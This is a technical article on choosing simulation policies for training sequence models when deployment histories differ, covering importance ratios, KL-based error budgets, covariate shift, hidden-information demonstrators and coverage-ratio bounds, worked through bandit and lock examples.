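# Choosing simulation policies for training histories when deployment histories differ

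## Why simulated histories differ from those met in deployment

Many machine-learning systems read a record of what has happened so far and use it to make a forecast, choose an action, or estimate future reward. Examples include recommender systems, game-playing programs, and language models that operate software. Engineers usually train such a system on records from a simulator or from the logs of an earlier system, in which some rule chose the actions. In deployment, a different rule chooses the actions, and that rule is often the new system itself. The records it then reads can be quite unlike its training records, so a low error on the training records is weak evidence of a low error on the new ones. Choosing the rule that generates the training records is a problem in reinforcement learning (the study of learning to act from rewards), statistics, and the theory of ideal prediction.

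A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to the present step. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each history. The *simulation policy*, which much of the literature calls the behaviour policy, generated the training histories. The *deployment policy*, or target policy, picks the actions once the system is in use. An *environment* gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The *prior* gives the frequency with which the simulator draws each environment.

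A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, is enough to show all of these. An episode lasts three pulls, so its *horizon* is three, and each pull pays one coin or nothing. The left lever pays half the time. The right lever pays 90% of the time in a rich environment and 10% of the time in a poor one, and the machines look identical from the outside. The simulator draws each environment with probability 0.5. Its simulation policy pulls left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 at every step. The deployment policy always pulls right.

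The best possible forecaster for this simulator is the *Bayesian mixture*, which averages the environments' predictions, weighted by each environment's probability given the history. Before the first pull of the right lever, the mixture gives it a 50% chance of paying out, halfway between the two machines' rates of 90% and 10%. If the first right pull pays out, the probability of a rich machine rises to 90% and the forecast for the next right pull rises to 82%. After a second payout, the forecast is 89%. Pulling the left lever doesn't change these probabilities, because it pays the same on both machines.

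### The probability of an episode

An episode alternates between two sources of chance: the policy supplies an action, then the environment supplies an observation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, writes the probability of a whole episode as the product of these contributions. With π for the policy, μ for the environment and hₜ for the history before step t, it is

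P(episode) = π(a₁) μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × π(a₃ | h₃) μ(o₃ | h₃, a₃)

for three steps, and so on for longer horizons. Take the episode in which someone pulls right three times and gets a coin each time.

| | Simulation policy | Deployment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy factors | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1 |
| Environment factors, rich machine | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Environment factors, poor machine | 0.001 | 0.001 |
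| Probability on a rich machine | 0.000729 | 0.729 |
| Probability on a poor machine | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

On either machine, the deployment policy makes this episode exactly 1,000 times as likely as the simulation policy does. The environment factors appear in both probabilities and cancel when one divides them, which leaves

π(a₁)/β(a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂)/β(a₂ | h₂) × π(a₃ | h₃)/β(a₃ | h₃),

where β is the simulation policy. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) writes the cancellation out line by line for the standard reinforcement-learning setting, in which a state takes the place of the full history. It is convenient because, as course material from McGill University (2022) notes, the environment's probabilities are generally unknown. An engineer who knows both policies can work out the ratio for any recorded episode without a model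 of the machine. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result the importance ratio and credits its use for judging one policy from another's records to work published in 2000. Since the ratio is the same on rich and poor machines, it is also the same for the blend of the two.

The cancellation requires the same environment, or the same mixture of environments, in the numerator and denominator. It also requires the simulation policy β to give every relevant action a nonzero probability. If β never pulls right, the ratio's denominator is zero.

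### What log loss fixes and what it leaves open

Training gives a neural network episodes and a score, but not the formula for the mixture. The usual score is *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave to the observation that occurred. The loss is one bit if that probability was 50% and two bits if it was 25%. A forecast of 100% has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong.

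Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why minimising this score across many environments produces the mixture. The simulator repeatedly draws an environment from the prior, runs an episode in it and adds up the losses. The network's input includes the history but not the environment's identity, so the training data in effect come from a single source, the blend of all environments in their prior proportions. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the network's forecasts relative to that blend, which is lowest when the forecasts equal the blend's probabilities for the next observation given the history. Those probabilities are the mixture's predictions. A network at the minimum therefore behaves as though it applied Bayes' rule at each step, even though its weights are frozen and its code contains no such rule.

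Their simplest demonstration used coins of unknown bias. After t tosses with n heads, the ideal forecast gives the next toss a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2) of landing heads, so three heads in four tosses give two thirds. They trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-toss sequences. Its memory states, when plotted, closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the formula uses. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) extended this to a set of prediction and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They found that trained networks matched the ideal in behaviour and, approximately, in the structure of the computation.

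A trained network matches the mixture exactly only if it can represent the mixture and the optimiser finds the minimum, as Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this line of work. Finite networks, finite data and imperfect optimisation prevent an exact match, so training produces a *learned approximation* whose distance from the ideal must be measured.

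The natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is the average number of extra bits that a forecaster pays for using Q when events really come from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is zero when Q agrees with P on everything P can produce, and infinite when Q gives probability zero to something P does produce. The average runs over P's events, each weighted by how often P produces it. Events that P never produces don't enter the sum, so the probability Q gives them matters only because it leaves less for the events P does produce.

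Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out the link to training for a system that only watches sequences and takes no actions. Its expected log loss equals the entropy of the blend, meaning the unpredictability that no forecaster can remove, plus the KL divergence from the blend to the learned approximation. Suwandi obtains the corresponding identity for histories that contain actions. The derivation is short. Write ξ for the mixture and ρ for the learned approximation, and subtract the mixture's expected loss from the network's. What remains is the average, over simulated episodes, of

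Σₜ log₂ [ξ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) / ρ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)].

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this sum is the log of a single fraction. Multiplying the top and bottom by the simulation policy's action probabilities leaves the fraction's value unchanged, but the top becomes the probability of the entire episode when the mixture supplies the observations, and the bottom becomes the probability of the same episode when the network supplies them. The average log of this fraction is, by definition, the KL divergence between two distributions over episodes, both of which take their actions from the simulation policy. This excess loss, in bits per episode, is the network's *training error budget*.

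One more step shows where the budget goes. The divergence splits into a sum over every history h and next action a:

excess loss = Σ d(h, a) × D(ξ(· | h, a) ‖ ρ(· | h, a)).

Here d(h, a) is the *occupancy*, the probability that a simulated episode reaches history h and that action a follows. Each local error counts in proportion to how often its history and action occur under the simulation policy.

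Suppose a network has learned the bandit perfectly except in one spot. After two rewarded pulls of the right lever, it forecasts a 50% chance of reward for a third pull, where the mixture forecasts 89%. This error adds half a bit of expected loss whenever it occurs. Under the simulation policy it occurs in only 0.041% of episodes, because it requires three right pulls with the first two rewarded. The expected loss per episode is therefore 2.9908 bits against a minimum of 2.9906, a difference too small for an engineer to notice. Under the deployment policy the error occurs in 41% of episodes and the excess loss is 0.2 bits, a thousand times as much. The coverage ratio is the largest such multiplier over all histories and actions.

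If the simulation policy always pulls left, a network that predicts the left lever correctly reaches zero excess loss whether it forecasts 10%, 90% or anything else for the right lever. Suwandi states the general result: zero excess loss forces agreement with the mixture wherever training occupancy is positive, and the objective does not constrain predictions anywhere else. Neither more episodes from the same policy nor a better optimiser will help.

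A network gives an output for any input, including histories unlike those in its training. Ortega and colleagues attribute these predictions to the network's generalisation ability, and single out sequences longer than those in training as a particular danger. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from a family of random sources for which an exact Bayesian algorithm exists. At that length, the larger networks matched the exact algorithm. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the exact algorithm still worked well, but recurrent networks got moderately worse and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, failed catastrophically, probably because of how they encode position. So two architectures with about the same training loss can behave very differently outside the training distribution, and the loss can't be used to predict which will do better.

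The budget also applies to the whole distribution of simulated episodes. Suwandi cautions that a low loss on the finite training sample does not establish it, and neither does a loss close to the best that one restricted family of models can reach.

### Three causes of mismatch

In some cases only the actions differ. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies such a case in bandit, pricing and stock-ordering problems. Its transformer reads a history and outputs an action, and it trains on the best action for each history, which the simulator can calculate because it knows the environment. Training and test environments come from the same distribution, but a fixed rule chose the actions in the training histories, while the test histories contain the transformer's own earlier actions. The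 finished transformer cannot generate its own training data, because its final weights do not exist until training ends. The training loss therefore does not directly guarantee anything about the test loss. Wang and colleagues also plotted 30 histories from each of several snapshots of the transformer taken during training, and the histories drifted as training went on. In this setting the cancellation applies in full, and the mismatch comes entirely from the ratios of action probabilities.

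Environments can also occur with different frequencies in training and deployment. Suppose the casino where the system is deployed has nine rich machines for every poor one, but the simulator assumed equal numbers. Even with the same policy in both places, the histories would differ, with more paid pulls of the right lever in the casino. The environment factors no longer cancel in the ratio of a history's two probabilities, because the numerator and denominator mix the environments in different proportions. Unlike a change of policy, this shift also changes the correct forecast. Before any pull of the right lever, the ideal forecast is 82% in the casino and 50% in the simulator, so even a network with zero excess loss in training starts out wrong. Evidence narrows the gap, and after a single paid pull the two forecasts are 89% and 82%. Li and Teng bound the damage for shifts in which no environment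 becomes more than C times as frequent as it was in training, and their bound keeps a term in log C even when the training error is zero. If the network is imperfect, its error in an environment that was rare in training can be far larger than the average suggests.

The remaining cause is an optimiser that searches for particular histories using the learned system's own output. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a protein engineer who trains a model to predict a useful property, such as fluorescence, from a protein's sequence, and then picks a new sequence for which the model predicts more of that property than any training sequence had. Such a search can end up in "pathological" regions where the predictions are attractive but untrustworthy. A policy fixed in advance may also reach regions the model has learned badly, but its choices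 don't depend on the direction of the model's errors there, as an optimiser's do. For example, in the bandit trained on left pulls alone, a planner that trusts a forecast of 30% for the right lever never pulls it, so the error stays hidden, but a planner that trusts a forecast of 70% pulls it at once.

Real deployments tend to have all three causes at once, but they are worth separating because their remedies differ. Covering more actions does not correct a wrong prior, and rare actions can still be missing from the data after the prior is improved. A simulation policy that would be adequate for any deployment policy chosen without looking at the model may be inadequate when an optimiser uses the model to choose one.

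### Covariate shift and feedback

In statistics, *covariate shift* means that the inputs occur with new frequencies while the correct output for each input stays the same. When the inputs are histories, a pure change of policy fits this definition, provided neither policy has access to the hidden identity of the environment. For example, after two pulls of the right lever that both paid out, the mixture's forecast is 89% regardless of which policy chose the pulls. A change of prior does not quite fit, for the reason just given.

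Ordinary covariate shift is manageable. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier trained on younger patients can collect unlabelled X-rays from its own, older patients before using the classifier. It can then estimate how much more or less common each kind of image is among its patients than in the training data, and reweight the training data to match. This works because the patients' ages do not depend on the classifier.

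Fannjiang and colleagues define *feedback covariate shift* as a setting in which the training data determine the distribution that the test input is drawn from, while the relation between input and output stays the same. The training data can determine this distribution through almost any procedure, including a complicated search that calls the trained model thousands of times. The test distribution does not exist until training has finished, so no one can sample from it in advance. And because the choice of test inputs depends on the same data that produced the model's errors, the error on the test inputs has, in their words, "an unknown and possibly complex relationship" with the error on the training data.

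Guarantees are still possible. Fannjiang and colleagues construct sets of plausible outputs that contain the true one with a chosen probability, for any prediction algorithm and any amount of training data. To use their method, one must know the ratio between the test and training densities, both for the actual training set and for hypothetical variants of it. Their theorem also assumes, in effect, that the search never selects inputs from a region where the training distribution has zero probability, but an unconstrained optimiser searching over histories isn't guaranteed to avoid such regions.

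In histories, the shift repeats because a deployed policy changes its own next input at every step, whereas in protein design the shift can happen once per round of experiments. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) formalises this repeated shift as *multistep feedback covariate shift*, where each new input may depend on all the data so far while the relation between input and output stays fixed. The one-step version is the special case of a single round, and adding an assumption of independence gives ordinary covariate shift.

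Retraining on fresh data runs into the same loop, because the retrained system acts differently again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study repeated retraining of predictors whose deployment changes the data they will meet. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to converge to a predictor that has nearly minimal loss and is calibrated against the outcomes its own use brings about. Wang and colleagues treat the training of their transformer as a problem of this kind.

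Perdomo and colleagues also allow a prediction to change the outcome it predicts, which covariate shift excludes. For example, drivers may take another road because of a traffic forecast. This does not happen in a bandit, because its levers do not react to forecasts. In recorded data, the assumption of a fixed correct output can fail in a way that is harder to see. Suwandi points out that if a demonstrator acted on information missing from the recorded history, the conditions under which excess loss equals KL divergence may not hold.

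## Checking that the correct prediction does not depend on the simulation policy

When a demonstrator acts on something missing from the record, the actions carry information about the environment. The choice of demonstrator then affects both how often each history occurs and the correct prediction after it. Covariate-shift results don't apply in this case, so an engineer should rule it out before calculating how much a mismatch can worsen predictions.

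The correct prediction does not depend on the simulation policy if the policy uses only what the recorded history contains. If two environments have produced the same recorded history, the policy must give each action the same probability in both. Suwandi assumes this *common-policy condition* throughout, with one policy that acts in every environment and never observes which environment it is in.

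### Why the action probabilities cancel

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an environment μ after a history is its prior probability times the probability of the history in that environment, divided by the sum of the same product over all environments. With w for the prior and β for the simulation policy, two rounds give

P(μ | history) = w(μ) β(a₁) μ(o₁ | a₁) β(a₂ | h₂) μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) / Σ_ν w(ν) β(a₁) ν(o₁ | a₁) β(a₂ | h₂) ν(o₂ | h₂, a₂).

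Every term in the sum contains the same two β factors, so they divide out:

P(μ | history) = w(μ) μ(o₁ | a₁) μ(o₂ | h₂, a₂) / Σ_ν w(ν) ν(o₁ | a₁) ν(o₂ | h₂, a₂).

The policy factors cancel here because the comparison is between environments, whereas the environment factors cancel in the ratio of one episode's probabilities under two policies. The remaining factors measure how well each environment predicted the observations, given the actions. The Bayesian mixture's forecast uses only these posterior probabilities and the environments' own predictions, so it is the same for every simulation policy that could have produced the history. If β depended on the environment, the formula would contain β(a₁ | μ) in the numerator and β(a₁ | ν) in the denominator, and these would not cancel.

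The policy may still use random numbers, even ones that the record omits. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, generated bandit records by drawing random frequencies for the arms and then giving extra weight to one arm picked at random. The record doesn't show which arm was favoured. But that arm was picked without regard to which one gives the highest average reward, so averaging over the possible favoured arms gives a factor that is the same in every environment.

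An algorithm that learns during the run also passes this check, provided the record starts when the algorithm does. A record taken from the middle of a run can fail, because the algorithm's behaviour depends on earlier results in the same environment that the record leaves out.

### Demonstrators with hidden information

Suppose a casino employee records the training episodes for the two-armed bandit and knows which machines are rich. The right lever pays 90% of the time on a rich machine and 10% of the time on a poor one. At every pull, the employee chooses the right lever with probability 0.9 on a rich machine and 0.1 on a poor one. Half the machines are rich, so the employee chooses the right lever on half of all pulls, and the data cover both levers well. But if the employee's first pull is on the right lever, that choice raises the probability that the machine is rich from 50% to 90%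 before any coin appears. A network that fits these records perfectly therefore predicts an 82% chance of a coin from that pull. When a deployment policy that doesn't know the machine's type makes the same pull, the true chance is 50%.

The error grows if the first right pull pays nothing and the policy pulls right again. The correct forecast is then 18%. In the employee's records, however, this history is nine times as common on rich machines as on poor ones, because the employee rarely pulls right twice on a poor machine. The network's forecast is therefore still 82%, and its excess log loss is 1.4 bits in deployment and zero in training. More records from the employee wouldn't reduce the error.

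*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such errors self-delusions. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize. When a model of the expert's records has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The wrong posterior differs from the correct one only because it includes the probability of the action given the environment. That factor must be left out when the system chose the action without the hidden information. In causal inference, such an action is an intervention, and only its effects are evidence.

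Their five-armed bandit shows how strong the effect can be. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. If an imitator counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. A missing reward divides those odds by only three, so each unrewarded pull doubles the odds when it should cut them to a third. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, such an imitator settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those it pulled the wrong arm 19 times. When the imitator did not count its own pulls as evidence, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs per method illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often the imitator settles on a wrong arm.

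Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while the expert states, at each step, what the expert would have done. The learner's action goes into the history, and the expert's answer serves only as the training target. Because the learner has no hidden information, its histories pass the test. This method requires an expert who is available during training. If an engineer has only recorded demonstrations, the rest of a recording stops applying once the learner departs from it. The engineer can't switch to another recording that starts with the learner's action, because it may come from a different environment. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem. Making progress with recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden information. The harm is small, though, when the observations soon reveal that information.

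An *unobserved confounder* is a hidden variable that influences both an action and what follows it, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption that there are none "no unobserved confounders". In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind affects both a compass and an expert's turns, so the two correlate in the demonstrations, and an imitator that can't see the wind may learn to steer by the compass. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden variables that the expert sees, which are privileged information, from those that the expert does not see, which contaminate the demonstrations as noise. Asking demonstrators what they knew is therefore not enough, because a gust that jerks the steering wheel and also pushes the car breaks the cancellation even if the driver never noticed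 it. An imitator can infer some privileged information from a long history.

Hidden information causes a further problem when its frequencies change. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies an expert who sees a context that the data omit, such as a patient's condition. The learner can fail even though it sees the context in deployment. Suppose a nurse gives one drug for condition A and another for condition B, and the records show drug 1 for 70% of patients and drug 2 for 30%, with no conditions listed. If 70% of those patients had condition A, the nurse gave drug 1 for A, but if only 30% had it, the nurse gave drug 1 for B. The records are identical in both cases, so the learner may guess wrong and give every patient the wrong drug.

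Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version for contexts that have no effect on how the situation evolves. When neither the rewards nor the context frequencies in the data are known, no number of demonstrations can distinguish some expert policies, and a policy that is optimal under one reward function can be the worst possible under another. Matching frequencies don't always help. The nurse's data still fit either rule if both conditions are equally common in the records and in deployment. But if the context has no effect on the reward, any policy that reproduces the expert's frequencies of states and actions is optimal, as long as every context met in deployment also occurs in the data. With access to rewards, their algorithm resamples the demonstrations and converges to an optimal policy.

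### Models of actions and observations together

The model can introduce the same confusion. A network trained on whole transcripts often predicts both actions and observations as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses an idealised version of this, a joint mixture of hypotheses that each assign a probability to the entire sequence. A causal mixture weights an environment by its prior and by how well it predicted the observations, given the actions. The joint mixture also gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the actions well, including the action just taken.

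They show that this can go wrong in an environment where each observation repeats the action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the full sequence of correct observations shrinks to zero. The causal mixture's probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions, because the copying environment has a fixed share of the prior.

The failure was shown in a narrow case, where an adversary chooses actions that no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent that plans with the joint mixture would ever take those actions. The failure also depends on the technicality that the probabilities in their universal mixture can sum to less than one. If the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the joint mixture eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even under adversarial actions. Whether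 this also holds for random environments is an open question.

They also note that the difference disappears if each hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment and the prior draws the two independently, because the action terms then factor out and leave the causal mixture. An engineer should look for this kind of independence in training data. If the same policy generated every episode, a joint model that fits perfectly makes the same predictions as the causal mixture on every history in the data.

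Pooling logs can make the correct prediction depend on the simulation policy. Suppose one casino has only rich machines and a logging program that pulls right 90% of the time, while another has only poor machines and a program that pulls right 10% of the time. Neither program has any information about its machines. But if their records are pooled in equal amounts, they have exactly the same statistics as the knowledgeable employee's, and a network trained on them makes the same mistakes. Suwandi therefore warns that modelling actions and responses jointly does not by itself show that a network approximates the causal mixture.

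### Truncated histories

A network with a limited context window may receive only part of the record. The simulation policy may then pass the test on the full record but fail it on that part.

Suwandi measures the cost of discarded context with an example of two rounds and only one available action. The first observation is a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second repeats it. A predictor that keeps the first bit has an expected log loss of one bit in the first round and zero in the second. A predictor that discards it loses one bit in each round. Truncation therefore costs exactly one bit per episode, however long training lasts. In general, the smallest possible excess loss is

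Σₜ I(oₜ ; hₜ | uₜ, aₜ),

where uₜ is the part of the history that the predictor keeps. Each term is the information, in bits, that the full history adds about the next observation once the predictor has uₜ and the action. The sum is a floor under the training error budget.

That example has only one action, so it can't show dependence on the policy, but the two-armed bandit can. Suppose the network's input contains only the previous round. One simulation policy pulls right first, pulls right again if a coin appears, switches to left if none does, and picks its third lever at random. Under this policy, a left pull in round two means that the right lever gave no coin in round one, so the best forecast for a right pull in round three is 18%. Under a policy that picks every lever at random, the best forecast for the same input is 50%. With the full history, the two policies lead to the same forecast.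 Without the first round, the network has to average over what could have happened in it, and the simulation policy determines the weights in that average.

A summary that loses nothing on the training histories may also lose something on histories that the simulation policy never produced, as Suwandi notes.

Engineers sometimes train language-model agents on full histories and then truncate the histories in deployment. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead applied the same truncation in both, training small models to use software tools with a window of three turns. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 22.6% of tasks per attempt with the short window and 9.4% with full histories. The window made little difference to an agent trained on full histories, which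 solved 15.9% with full histories and 16.1% with truncated ones. Using the same window in training and deployment removes the mismatch in input format, but the best output for a truncated input can still depend on which policy generated the episodes.

### Predicting an expert's actions

Many systems output actions instead of forecasts and learn from actions that an expert supplies. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse a general version. One algorithm, the simulation policy, generates a trajectory. At each step an expert adds a recommended action, and a network learns to predict the recommendation from the history so far. The expert may see more than the network does. The ideal network then outputs the expert's recommendation averaged over everything hidden from it:

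target(a | hₜ) = E[expert's probability of a | hₜ].

The average is over the possible environments and the possible ways the simulation policy would complete the trajectory. What the expert sees determines whether the target depends on that policy.

If the expert sees only the past, there is nothing to average, and the target is the expert itself. *Algorithm distillation*, which trains a network to imitate a learning algorithm, works this way. But its expert usually generates the histories too, so replacing the simulation policy also replaces the target. Lin and colleagues point out that if the algorithm performs badly, the imitator will too, regardless of the number of trajectories.

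If the expert knows the environment and recommends the best action for it, the average is only over environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The simulation policy cancels out of these probabilities. In the bandit, the right lever is best on a rich machine and the left lever is best on a poor one. The target probability of pulling right is therefore 50% at the start and 90% after one right pull that pays out, whichever policy produced the record. Choosing actions with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is best. A poor simulation policy doesn't change this target, though it can increase the number of trajectories needed for training.

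The target generally does depend on the simulation policy if the expert sees the whole trajectory but not the environment. The expert then estimates the best action partly from steps after the one it is labelling, and the simulation policy generates those steps. Suppose the expert recommends right if more than half of the right pulls in a three-pull record were rewarded, and left otherwise. When the simulation policy always pulls right, the expert recommends right in 50% of episodes. When the policy pulls right with probability 0.1, this falls to 13%, mainly because most records then contain no right pulls, and the network learns a different first move as a result.

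This dependence disappears if the expert samples its recommendation from the posterior probability, given the full record, that each action is the best. Averaged over possible later data, this posterior equals the posterior given the data so far, so the target is again Thompson sampling. Lin and colleagues require only approximate agreement. Their bound on lost reward includes a term that grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the expert's recommendations and the full-record posterior.

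Lee and colleagues developed the *decision-pretrained transformer*, which learns from an expert that knows the environment. They require the data to satisfy *compliance*, meaning that each action is independent of the environment given the current state and the record so far. This is the same as the common-policy condition. They prove that two compliant data sources that can produce the same histories give the same ideal target, even if one source is Thompson sampling and the other is a quite different learning algorithm.

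They also trained a model on data that break the condition, by mixing varying fractions of optimal actions into the records. Their original model resembled Thompson sampling. The new one behaved more like a cautious rule that gives lower scores to actions with little data, and it did better on new records that contained many expert actions. Such caution makes sense for those records, because a frequent action in them is more likely to be a good one. But inferring quality from frequency becomes a self-delusion if the model collects its own records, where an action can be frequent only because the model kept choosing it.

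Their theorem assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks behave as an exact fit would. In their bandits, the network's action probabilities should depend only on each arm's pull count and total reward. They altered histories while keeping these quantities the same or nearly the same, and compared the action probabilities across 5,000 environments. Decision-pretrained transformers failed every test. An architecture that ignores order by design passed when the pulls were reordered but failed when the researchers replaced the rewards. A variant that also predicts rewards failed too, although its choices in one type of bandit were about as good as Thompson sampling's.

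With 5,000 environments, these tests can detect very small deviations. One alteration sorted the pulls by reward, which gives histories that almost never occur in training, so some of the failures may reflect poor coverage. Compliance guarantees only that two data sources share an ideal target, so two networks trained on them can still differ.

### Checks and remedies

In a simulator, an engineer knows the environment behind every episode and can run most of these checks directly.

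- Train two predictors of the simulation policy's next action, one of which also receives the environment's identity. If the identity improves the predictions, the policy has hidden information. Add that information to the record if the deployed system will have it too. Otherwise, generate new episodes with a policy that lacks it, or have the expert label histories that the learner produced.
- For pooled logs, check whether different policies ran in different environments. If they did, run every policy in the same mix of environments. In an explicit mixture model, weight the environments by their predictions of observations alone.
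- Compare the log loss of a predictor that reads full histories with that of one that reads truncated histories. If the full histories help, lengthen the window or carry the missing facts forward in a summary. If neither is possible, generate the training episodes with a policy close to the deployment policy.
- Find out whether the expert sees later steps when it labels earlier ones. If it does, replace its labels with the environment's true best action, or draw them from the posterior given the full record.

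## Calculating how far the mismatch can multiply the error

If a setup passes these checks, changing the policy changes how often each history occurs but not the learned approximation's error after that history. The training error budget and the coverage ratio then limit the error in deployment.

Both numbers are easy to calculate for a lock with ten binary digits, an example that Suwandi states for any number of digits. An episode is ten presses, each a 0 or a 1. The lock gives no feedback until the tenth press, after which it pays one coin or nothing. For 1,023 of the 1,024 possible strings, it pays half the time, and a learned model of the lock predicts this correctly. For the remaining string, ten zeros, it pays a quarter of the time, but the model predicts three quarters. The simulation policy picks every digit at random, and the deployment policy always presses 0. There is only one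 environment, so the Bayesian mixture is the lock itself.

### Occupancy and the coverage ratio

Write d_π(h, a) for the occupancy of history h and action a under the deployment policy π, and d_β(h, a) for their occupancy under the simulation policy β. Occupancy leaves out the observation after a, since that is what the model has to predict. The coverage ratio is

κ = max d_π(h, a) / d_β(h, a),

where the maximum runs over all steps, histories and actions. A pair that neither policy reaches counts as zero. A pair that only the deployment policy reaches makes κ infinite. The ratio is never below 1, because the occupancies at each step sum to one under both policies.

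The environment's probabilities cancel in each of these fractions, leaving the product of the action-probability ratios from the first step through a. In the lock, each 0 contributes a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so the product is 2 after the first 0, 4 after the second, and 1,024 after the tenth. Strings containing a 1 have a ratio of zero because the deployment policy never produces them, so κ is 1,024.

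### From training loss to deployment loss

Write k(h, a) for the KL divergence from the mixture's forecast to the learned approximation's forecast after history h and action a, and η for the training error budget. The budget weights these local errors by the simulation policy's occupancies, and the excess log loss in deployment weights them by the deployment policy's:

deployment excess = Σ d_π(h, a) k(h, a)
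≤ Σ κ d_β(h, a) k(h, a)
= κ η.

The inequality holds term by term. By the definition of κ, each deployment occupancy is at most κ times the corresponding training occupancy. Multiplying both sides by k preserves the inequality because k is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The last line moves the constant κ outside the sum.

After ten zeros, the model's local error is

¼ log₂(¼ / ¾) + ¾ log₂(¾ / ¼) = ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits.

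Random presses produce that string once in 1,024 episodes, so the training error budget is 0.79/1,024, or about 0.00077 bits. The deployment policy produces it in every episode, so its error is the full 0.79 bits. This is exactly 1,024 times the budget, so the deployment error equals the bound.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state the same step for any error function and any two distributions. The result is a worst-case bound, and the lock reaches it because all of the model's error is on the pair with the highest ratio. If the model had the same budget of 0.00077 bits but its error were spread evenly over all 1,024 strings, its error under the deployment policy would also be 0.00077 bits, so the mismatch would not increase it. The budget does not show which of these cases holds. Suwandi proves that a maximum ratio of this kind is the smallest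 constant that works for every pattern of local errors, so a better guarantee requires some knowledge of where the errors are.

### From prediction error to value error

Log loss matters to an engineer mainly through its effect on decisions. Let the return of an episode be a number between 0 and 1, such as the lock's coin. The value of a policy is its expected return. The learned approximation also implies a value for the policy, which is the expected return if the approximation supplied the observations. The value error is the gap between these two values.

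The bound on this gap starts from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Two expected returns can't differ by more than this distance. A return multiplies each episode's difference in probability by a number between 0 and 1, and the most damaging choice is 1 for every episode that one distribution makes likelier and 0 for the rest. That choice describes an event, so its effect is at most the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then says that the distance is at most √((ln 2 / 2) × D), where D is the KL divergence in bits and ln 2 converts bits to natural units. Since D is at most κη in deployment,

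value error ≤ √((ln 2 / 2) × κ × η).

For the lock this gives √(0.347 × 1,024 × 0.00077), or about 0.52. The true value of always pressing 0 is 0.25 and the model's estimate is 0.75, so the actual error is 0.5.

The small gap between the bound and the actual error comes from Pinsker's inequality, and it closes as the errors shrink. If the lock gave a reward 45% of the time after ten zeros and the model predicted 55%, the bound would be 0.1002 and the actual error 0.1. The square root is therefore unavoidable, and halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the budget to a quarter. A guarantee of 0.05 for this lock requires a budget of about 0.000007 bits per episode, a hundredth of the budget that already looked negligible.

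Longer horizons make a low training loss even less informative. In a 20-digit lock with the same flaw, the ratio is about a million and the budget is 0.00000076 bits, a thousandth of the earlier figure, but the value error is still 0.5. If the return is a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, one per step, the bound must also be multiplied by the number of steps.

When there are several environments, the bound applies to values averaged over the prior, not to each environment separately. It also covers only one policy at a time. It remains valid for a policy chosen with the model's help, but that policy's ratio can be large. A planner using this model would choose the ten zeros because the model overestimates their value.

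### When the ratio is infinite

If the simulation policy instead always presses 1 after nine zeros, it never completes the bad string. If the deployment policy enters ten zeros in 2% of episodes and otherwise behaves identically, the ratio is infinite. No finite bound on the deployment log loss can then follow, because the model may give zero probability to what the lock does after the tenth zero. But the return can't exceed 1, and the deployment policy enters ten zeros in only 2% of episodes.

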